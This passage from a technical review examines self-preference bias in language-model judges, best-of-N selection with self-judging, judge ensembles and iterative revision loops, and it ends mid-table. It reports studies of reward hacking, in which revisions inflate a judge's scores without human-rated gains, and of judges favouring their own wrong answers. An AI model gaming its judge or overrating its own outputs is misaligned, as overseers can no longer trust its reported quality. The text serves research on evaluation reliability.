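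One study first measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The score is the judge's rate of agreement with votes for its own answer, minus its rate of agreement with votes for the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%) but only 118 of 278 votes for the other model's answers (42.5%). The difference of 52 percentage points was the highest of the eight models tested.

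Noisy votes alone can produce a score this high. Suppose that people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time, and let q be the share of comparisons in which GPT-4's answer is better. GPT-4 won 87.6% of these votes, so

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.876,

which gives q = 0.97. About 78% of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A perfect judge would overrule those mistakes, agreeing with 99.7% of the votes for GPT-4 and 22% of the votes against it. It would score 78 points, more than GPT-4 did, without any bias.

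Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in a pair. Of six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, four favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. These four behaved much the same whether or not one of the answers was their own, so how familiar the text was seemed to matter more than who wrote it.

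The test left out GPT-4, the model with the largest apparent bias, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. Newer Llama models also favoured low-perplexity answers, but the data contained none of their own answers, so the researchers couldn't test whether these models favoured their own writing beyond the effect of perplexity.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers instead of votes. Eleven open judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH-500, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and a programming test.

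Stronger models favoured their own answers more, and the answers they favoured were mostly correct. On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Weaker judges tended to make this mistake less often.

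The 97% reflects the model's ability to solve problems more than its ability to judge them, since even a judge that always picks its own answer is right whenever that answer is correct. The 86% is more relevant to self-reward. It resembles a false-positive rate, except that the judge also had a correct answer to compare against.

### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it, in which case choosing its own wrong answer is no sign of favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

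Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer),

with a correct answer as the alternative both times. For tasks such as translation and summarising, "wrong" means worse than the alternative in the opinion of outside models.

The researchers reran four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery's and Wei-Lin Chen's teams, on 37,448 queries. They found zero or negative self-preference in 44% of the experiments, and about half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant. The result reversed for GPT-4's summaries, with the model about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior one from another model.

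The earlier measurements counted random choices as bias, as the results for one tiny model show. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured bias as the share of comparisons that a judge awarded to itself minus the share that three outside models awarded to it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 points when compared with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But a judge that chooses at random awards itself half of all comparisons, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of them, its bias score is 42 points. Roytburg's team found that the tiny model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers about 50% of the time, as a judge choosing at random would.

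Some self-preference survived the better baseline, especially in large models on MMLU. The table shows the Qwen2.5 judges, in percent.

| Parameters | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| 72 billion | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

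This supports the earlier finding that stronger models favour themselves more when they are wrong. The evidence on MATH-500 is weaker, because seven of the eleven judges had negative values there and the two with significant self-preference had given only 20 and 24 wrong answers.

The baseline matches wrong answers with other wrong answers, but doesn't control for how convincing they are. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than those of the models it is compared with. The two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question may also pick different options. A judge that still judges C to be correct would favour any text arguing for C, including its own. Comparing its answer only with other models' answers that also chose C would separate this preference for its own conclusion from a preference for its own writing.

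Averaging over all questions, rather than looking only at wrong answers, also helps explain why findings about model size conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, with only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their measure covers all questions, and larger models have fewer wrong answers to favour. For example, a model that is wrong half the time and favours its wrong answers by 3 points has an average excess of 1.5 points across all questions. A model that is wrong 5% of the time and favours its wrong answers by 19 points has an average excess of about 1 point, even though it is much more likely to be misled by its errors.

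### Rubrics and newer models

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges that check one criterion at a time, which is closer to the way many self-rewards work. The twelve models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 families. Programs supplied the true verdicts for two benchmarks, IFEval (instructions such as "no commas") and LiveCodeBench (code).

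For each judge, the researchers divided its false-positive rate on its own outputs by its average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a judge equally lenient to both gets a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38.0% of the tests that the code had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code, a ratio of 20.

One possible reason is that GPT-5's mistakes are subtler. When Pombal's team compared only outputs that the twelve judges found similarly hard to assess, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group, where it was zero. When they counted only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5's bugs may still have been harder to find.

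GPT-5 was an extreme case. Ten of the other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2 on code. On IFEval, only two of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without programmatic answers, the Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own outputs than with others'.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the two proposed explanations on nine open models. They first compared a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs within the same quarter of the perplexity range. Then they asked the judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for the outputs it did and didn't recognise. The table gives the ratios.

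| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own output, recognised | Own output, not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the first column would be close to 1. It is for IFEval and HealthBench, but not for code. The result for code isn't decisive, because a quarter of the range is wide, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most familiar within it. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

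Recognition made a clear difference on code, but a judge may identify an output as its own because it rates the output highly, rather than the reverse. Checking whether judges also overrate other models' outputs that they mistake for their own would help show which explanation is right.

Style matters too. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The drop could mean that the model favours familiar phrasing or that it recognises its own writing, because rewriting removes both the familiar phrasing and the clues to authorship.

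The pattern persists in more recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Naming the models reduced the effect by about 0.09 places, whereas name labels had swayed GPT-4 on XSUM.

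Every judge ranked the same answers, so a model doesn't appear to favour itself merely because it writes well. But the baseline is other models' rankings, so it can't show which judge was right. A model that treats a certain warning as essential will include it in its own answer and mark down answers without it. It would then appear to favour its own answer, even if the other judges had given the warning too little weight.

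Making judges reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval either.

### What self-preference could do to a search

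These experiments scored finished answers without searching for higher-scoring ones, so applying their results to search is an inference. In a search, the judge has usually written all the candidates itself. If it added the same bonus to everything it had written, best-of-N would still choose the same candidate. But a search that stops once a score passes a threshold, as LatentSeek does, would stop too early and accept more wrong answers.

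A bonus for familiar text would also change the ranking, because some answers are more familiar than others. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus 0.4 times its familiarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct but awkward answer with quality 0.7 and familiarity 0.2 scores 0.78, while a fluent wrong answer with quality 0.5 and familiarity 0.9 scores 0.86, so the judge ranks the wrong answer higher.

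Such a judge would help keep a search near fluent writing, which might prevent some of the garbling seen in LatentSeek's openings. It would also reward fluent mistakes, such as familiar solution methods applied to the wrong problem. A judge from another model family could remove the preference for the model's own style, but not the errors that both models rate as correct.

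## Picking the best of many samples with a self-judge

Best-of-N returns only text that the model would normally write, so it avoids the garbled openings that LatentSeek produces. But as N grows, the samples are more likely to include a wrong candidate that the judge accepts. Zhou measured this effect on programming problems, using hidden tests to check which programs worked.

### Sixteen programs for each problem

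Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs without seeing the tests or running the code. If the judge accepted any of the programs for a problem, the procedure returned one of those at random.

| | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the returned program | 47% | 88% |
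| Returned program passes the hidden tests | 27% | 29% |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.20 | 0.588 |

Sampling fifteen extra programs per problem almost doubled the approval rate but raised the success rate by only two points. Zhou repeated the experiment with new sets of programs and found a similar gap between the two rates, averaging 0.547.

Other models then judged the same 1,920 programs, some of them under both a strict and a lenient prompt. The table gives the judge–truth gap for the best of 16.

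| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (its own programs) | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

The larger Qwen judge had a smaller gap, but for Llama the wording of the prompt mattered far more than any difference in size. A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer returned programs than actually worked. In a separate test on single programs, Llama with a strict prompt accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more lenient prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. A gap near zero therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that rejects almost everything can have one too.

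Zhou also tried *commit-first judging*, in which the judge writes its own answer, here a sketch of an algorithm, before comparing it with the candidate. This cut the gap for the 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227 but raised it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because the small model was comparing candidates with its own solutions, which were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge had almost the same gap as the 8-billion one, at 0.225. Making the judges write a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

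The gap also appears in mathematics. Ministral-3-8B wrote and judged 16 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and its gap reached 0.348 even with the strict prompt, which had made Ministral judge Qwen's programs too harshly. The exact figure is uncertain because about a third of Ministral's solutions contained no readable final answer.

### The accuracy limit for a yes-or-no judge

The limit that made LatentSeek's accuracy level off also applies to best-of-N. With a again as the share of candidates that are correct, the judge accepts each one with probability

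s = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR.

The chance that it accepts at least one of N candidates is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches one as N grows, but an accepted candidate is still correct with probability a·TPR/s, the limit on accuracy. If a question with no accepted candidate counts as a failure, the accuracy of best-of-N is

(a·TPR / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula along with versions for several models and for graded scores.

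If a = 0.27, as in Zhou's experiment, and the judge accepts half of the correct programs and 40% of the wrong ones, then s = 0.135 + 0.292 = 0.427, and the limit is 0.135/0.427, or 31.6%. Accuracy in the table starts at 27% because we assume that the procedure returns a rejected candidate when the judge accepts none.

| N | At least one candidate accepted | Returned candidate correct | Judge–truth gap |
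|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 27.0% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 89.2% | 30.8% | 0.58 |
| 16 | 99.99% | 31.6% | 0.68 |

After four candidates, further sampling adds less than a percentage point of accuracy. The calculation assumes that the candidates for a question are independent, that the procedure picks at random among the accepted ones, and that a, TPR and FPR are the same for every question.

Many real judges are better than this invented one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. With those rates and a = 0.27, the limit would be 48%. Zhou's Qwen3-1.7B judge also did better than the invented one when tested on single programs, accepting about 88% of the correct ones and 44.5% of the wrong ones. By the formula, about 42% of the programs it accepts should work.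 But in the best-of-16 test, the judge accepted 88% of the returned programs, and only 29% of all returned programs worked, so at most a third of the accepted programs worked.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that problems differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, every program works for 27 of 100 problems and every program fails for the other 73. A judge with Zhou's rates would look useful when all the programs are pooled, but selection couldn't help, because no problem has both a right and a wrong program. Real data fall between this extreme and the formula's assumption that all problems are equally hard. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44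 of the 128 problems.

Approvals that come after many attempts are also less trustworthy, because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems usually have an accepted program after a few attempts, so later approvals are mostly on harder ones. On a problem for which only 2% of programs work, 4% of the programs accepted by a judge with Zhou's rates would be correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the share of false approvals rose with the number of attempts a model needed before a checker accepted its answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same problem with human-written tests as the checker. When the analysis penalised wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often small.

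### Ranking answers to the same question

The most common way to check a judge is to measure how well its scores correlate with a trusted measure of quality across many questions and answers. This check has the same weakness as the pooled error rates. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard one deserve 0.3 and 0.2. If a judge scores them 80, 85, 20 and 25, the correlation is 0.97, even though the worse answer to each question gets the higher score.

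Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The answers came from large Llama models, and Landesberg used a stored reference score to measure their quality. To test how well GPT-5 could tell apart answers to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its answers. The correlation with the reference fell from 0.47 to 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

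GPT-5 chose the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. One obstacle was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

Direct comparison broke most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%. Both figures were inflated by 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where Landesberg counted the tokens each method used, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring answers separately.

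The quality of the judge made a large difference on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

These judges were mostly scoring other models' answers, and the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. A small pilot is closer to the usual form of best-of-N, because all four answers to each prompt came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. It fits the idea that samples from one model resemble each other more than answers from different models do, which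 makes them harder to rank.

### When extra samples make the answer worse

If a yes-or-no judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones on each question, drawing more samples eventually stops helping but does no harm. With a graded score, drawing more samples can do harm, because a larger sample can contain more extreme scores. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies this in a simple mathematical setting where answers are numbers and the judge gives higher scores to those closer to its own target, which may be wrong.

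Suppose that the right answer is 1, the model's answers follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's target is 3. The expected squared error of the selected answer is then roughly:

| Candidates | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 4.0 |

With few candidates, choosing answers close to 3 also brings them closer to 1. With more candidates, the chosen answers overshoot 1, and choosing from 100 gives a worse result than taking a single answer. If the judge's target were 1, more candidates would always help.

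Halder and Pehlevan derive a condition for a softer form of selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/T). A high temperature T makes the choice nearly random, while T = 0 gives ordinary best-of-N. Let d be the model's average answer minus the right answer, j the average answer minus the judge's target, and σ² the variance of the answers. Define

C₁ = 2dj + σ², C₂ = C₁ + j², t = T/(2σ²).

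When T is large compared with σ² and C₁ is positive, a limited number of samples is best if t is below t* = 3C₂/C₁. The best number is then about (4/3) · t*/(t* − t). In the example, d = −1 and j = −3, so t* is 6.9, and at t = 3 the best number is between two and three. Moving the judge's target further out raises t*, so extra samples eventually do harm over a wider range of temperatures.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026) state the idea more generally in their conference slides. Mild selection helps when higher scores go with smaller errors. Strong selection can make results worse if errors also tend to be larger the further the score is from its average in either direction.

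Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same pattern in language models. Llama 3 8B answered GSM8K questions, and Mistral-7B judged the answers. With a simple judging prompt, the error was lowest at a limited number of samples, and there was also a best temperature for the selection. When the judge was instead a model trained to check each step of a solution, Llama's error kept falling as the number of samples, N, grew. It fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.187), so doubling N removed about 12% of the remaining error. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. Both judges were different models from the one that wrote the answers.

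### Averaging several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

As J grows, the first term shrinks and the total approaches ρσ². Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab tested four real judge models and found that they were equivalent to about that many independent judges.

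Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.2, their scores are the same as if the answer were 0.2 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a program's tests.

Using judges with different blind spots also limits how much selection can exploit the error that remains in their average score. Let v be the variance of that error across answers to one question. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, the answer selected from N candidates is overrated by at most √(2v · log N) on average, apart from any offset that applies equally to all answers. This bound grows slowly, rising by 41% when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 256. Reducing the error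 that the judges share lowers v, but adding judges with the same blind spots hardly changes it.

In a test on GSM8K, five judge models scored 32 answers per problem from a very small model that solved 3% of problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all combinations of judges, the full panel beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for more than a third of the problems, so the judges' shared errors made the panel miss most of the problems it could have got right.

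Other judges show a similar overlap. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight model judges. In Zhou's test on single programs, three judges from the Qwen and Gemma families all accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

### Two hundred answers with fifty checks each

Self-judging has also worked well, though it took a lot of computation. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In every check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. An answer's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three scores were within five percentage points of each other and the answers differed,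 the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best of 200 by self-judging | Correct answer among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

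Self-judging beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, though each result comes from a single run. On one AIME problem, 124 of the model's 200 attempts gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one attempt gave the right answer, 601. Majority voting picks 1, but self-judging picks 601 because that solution passed 98% of its checks, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the answer 1.

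The pairwise comparisons were essential on MATH, where self-judging without them got 457 questions right, three fewer than voting. Zhao and colleagues argue that models often overlook errors unless something shows them where to look, and that the step where two solutions to the same problem differ does this. Rewriting helped a little. With it, the judge accepted 17% of wrong answers in a set from MATH, down from 18%, and rejected 14% of correct ones, down from 16%. On AIME, the two rates fell from 12% and 11% to 7% each.

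More surprisingly, a larger pool made selection more accurate even on questions where a correct answer was already present, although more wrong answers were competing for the top score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer with a clear, rigorous argument, which the judge can recognise more easily. Iyengar's formula for graded scores allows for this. When a search returns the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy at large N depends on how reliable the very highest scores are, not on the average reliability of accepted answers. This accuracy can be higher than the yes-or-no limit, as it apparently was for Gemini, or lower, as in Halder and Pehlevan's example.

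The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding poor candidates after ten checks reduced this to around $200. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less from judging itself. Its self-judged answers beat voting by 5 questions on MATH and 12 on LiveBench Math, but tied with voting on LiveBench Reasoning.

Simple prompts also did much worse than the full procedure. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their experiments and asked other models whether individual answers were correct. GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was specially trained to reason, identified 69%.

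### What separates the gains from the failures

Gemini's judge was much better at telling right from wrong than Qwen3-1.7B's. With its error rates on MATH, the yes-or-no limit for a model that is right 27% of the time would be 65%, compared with 42% for Qwen3-1.7B's judge. Gemini also had more problems where choosing could help. Of 15 AIME problems, it solved one with a single answer but produced a correct answer to 11 within 200 attempts, so many problems had both right and wrong candidates.

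The number of checks matters less than whether they make different mistakes. For example, a judge might accept any correct answer 95% of the time, half of the wrong answers 70% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Its false-positive rate for a single check is then 40%, and with a at 0.27, the accuracy limit is 47%. If the judge checks each answer many times and goes by the majority, it accepts every correct answer, but also every wrong answer in the more convincing half. The false-positive rate rises to 50% and the limit falls to 43%.

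Iyengar proves that repeated majority votes lower the limit exactly when they multiply the false-positive rate by a larger factor than the true-positive rate. Real model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA's science questions. Zhao and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the share of checks each answer passed instead of a majority verdict. In the AIME example, a majority vote would have accepted both the right answer and the wrong one, which passed 76% of its checks.

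How much a judge helps also depends on its relationship to the model that wrote the answers. Lu and colleagues had 12 models judge each other's answers, sampling up to ten times until the judge accepted one. Judges from other model families helped more than judges from the same family. Models more often accepted wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Reasoning training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35 percentage points and made them more useful as judges of other families, but less useful as judges of themselves.

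Judging also helps more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as sudoku. Lu and colleagues point out that matrix multiplication also involves calculation, but models don't find it much easier to check than to do.

None of these conditions gives a single best number of samples. Iyengar proposes testing a model and its judge on a small set of questions with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples each. The results are then used to divide the budget between writing answers and checking them. On new questions from seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

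## Revising essays and prompts to satisfy a model judge

In iterative revision, the judge scores and criticises a candidate and the author then rewrites it, whereas best-of-N leaves candidates unchanged. Criticism carries more information than a score, so it can guide real improvements, but it also reveals what the judge rewards.

### Five revisions of a college essay

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that reward hacking can occur without training. The researchers used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The same model, given different prompts, acted as both judge and author. The judge criticised each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, overall and on a rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and the author rewrote it. The researchers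 ran five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, and again with GPT-4.

To check the judge, 23 annotators scored the essays using the same rubric. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught the humanities. Three of them scored each essay. No annotator saw two essays from the same series of revisions, so they couldn't reward an essay for seeming to have improved.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge still gave higher scores than the annotators, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

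In an example from GPT-3.5, small revisions raised the scores of an essay in which a student describes a choral speaking practice that most of the team missed. The first revision kept the events, times and numbers and mostly swapped words, so that "a shadow enveloping me" became "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8. The judge then suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The next revision reworded the opening and added two sentences at the end claiming that the experience had shaped it, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the following round the essay was unchanged, but the judge cut the score for details from 9 to 7. A two-point change in one essay's score can therefore be noise.

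### What the controls suggest about the cause

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the conversation in its context. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human ones. Using a model as the judge therefore does not by itself explain the inflation, which appeared when the conversation was included.

In another control, the researchers varied how much history the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three previous rounds, giving four combinations and 92 series of revisions per model. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap grew more with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

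The model overrated the essays when it judged them after the conversation, but not when it judged them without it, so the problem seems to lie in how the conversation affects the judge's reading. This counts against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that an author and a judge built on the same model, with the same text in view, come to misread the rubric in the same way, so that revision drifts towards an essay both overrate. If the essays themselves were the cause, the model should have overrated them without the conversation too. A judge that sees its own criticism followed by a new draft may treat the draft as better simply because it came after the criticism. It may also stick to what it wrote before, as in the choral speaking example, where its fourth review repeated the entire third review word for word before adding new criticism.

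Neither habit explains why the amount of history the author sees should matter. A judge that sees three rounds has the same earlier reviews in its context whether the author sees three rounds or one.

The puzzle may come from the small sample, since each combination had only 23 series of revisions. Suppose the gap between judge and human scores varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of one point. The average gap is then uncertain by about 2/√23, or 0.42 points either way, and the difference between two combinations by about 0.59. One combination could pass a significance test and another fail it even if their true gaps were nearly equal. Testing the difference between the combinations directly would give stronger evidence that shared context is the cause. The study also covers just one kind of writing, in which quality is partly a matter of taste, and two models from one company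 are too few to show that more capable models are less prone to the problem.

### Shared context in newer models

Later evidence supports the idea that context generally affects a model's ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that ten models, including GPT-5, tended to rate the same output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when they saw it in a new one.

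Starting a fresh conversation doesn't always produce a better review, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%.

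These data are weak. Song excluded one set of reviews because 92% of its findings appeared verbatim in the script that wrote the result files, and the remaining records contain no raw model output. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

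### Revision loops in 2026

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, used Qwen3.6-35B to review and edit 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, with ten rounds per paper. The editing rules ranged from allowing only cosmetic changes to an adversarial version that allowed invented results. The loop worked in some scenarios, raising the overall score for 36% of the papers. The reviewer saw only the current version of each paper, so the modest success rate fits Pan and colleagues' finding that scores inflate less when the judge doesn't see the earlier conversation, though the studies' tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison.

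*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer counterpart to the essay experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at two levels of reasoning effort, revised patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. In one version it received criticism from a separate judge, and in the other it was only asked to improve the draft. The table gives the judge's average score out of 10.

| Reasoning effort | First draft | Revised without criticism | Revised with criticism |
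|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-high | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

At the lower effort, plain revision produced 0.90 of the 1.28 points gained. The other 0.38 depended on the judge's criticism, so that part is the most likely to reflect tailoring to that judge. A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts. The attorney's scores correlated with the judge's at 0.83 for the quality of figures, but at only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The two sets of scores for claims were only 0.32 points apart on average, so the correlation may be low partly because the drafts hardly differed on claims. Even so, a rise in the judge's score for claims would be poor evidence of a better patent.

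Revising for a model judge could also push writing towards the style models already produce. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a judge compared human-written sections of published papers with versions by models such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8, and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The researchers assumed that the human sections were better. They then adjusted the judge's rubrics using human-written examples, after which it preferred the human sections in new papers as well.

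### Revision with outside information

Models can often revise well once they know what is wrong. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models up to five turns on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. When the models had to find their own faults, most barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. These scores overstate what ordinary criticism could achieve, because most of the checklists came from reference answers and listing the missed requirements gives away part of the answer.

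Wrong criticism can be worse than no criticism. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this on instructions whose constraints a program can check.

| Feedback to the author | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
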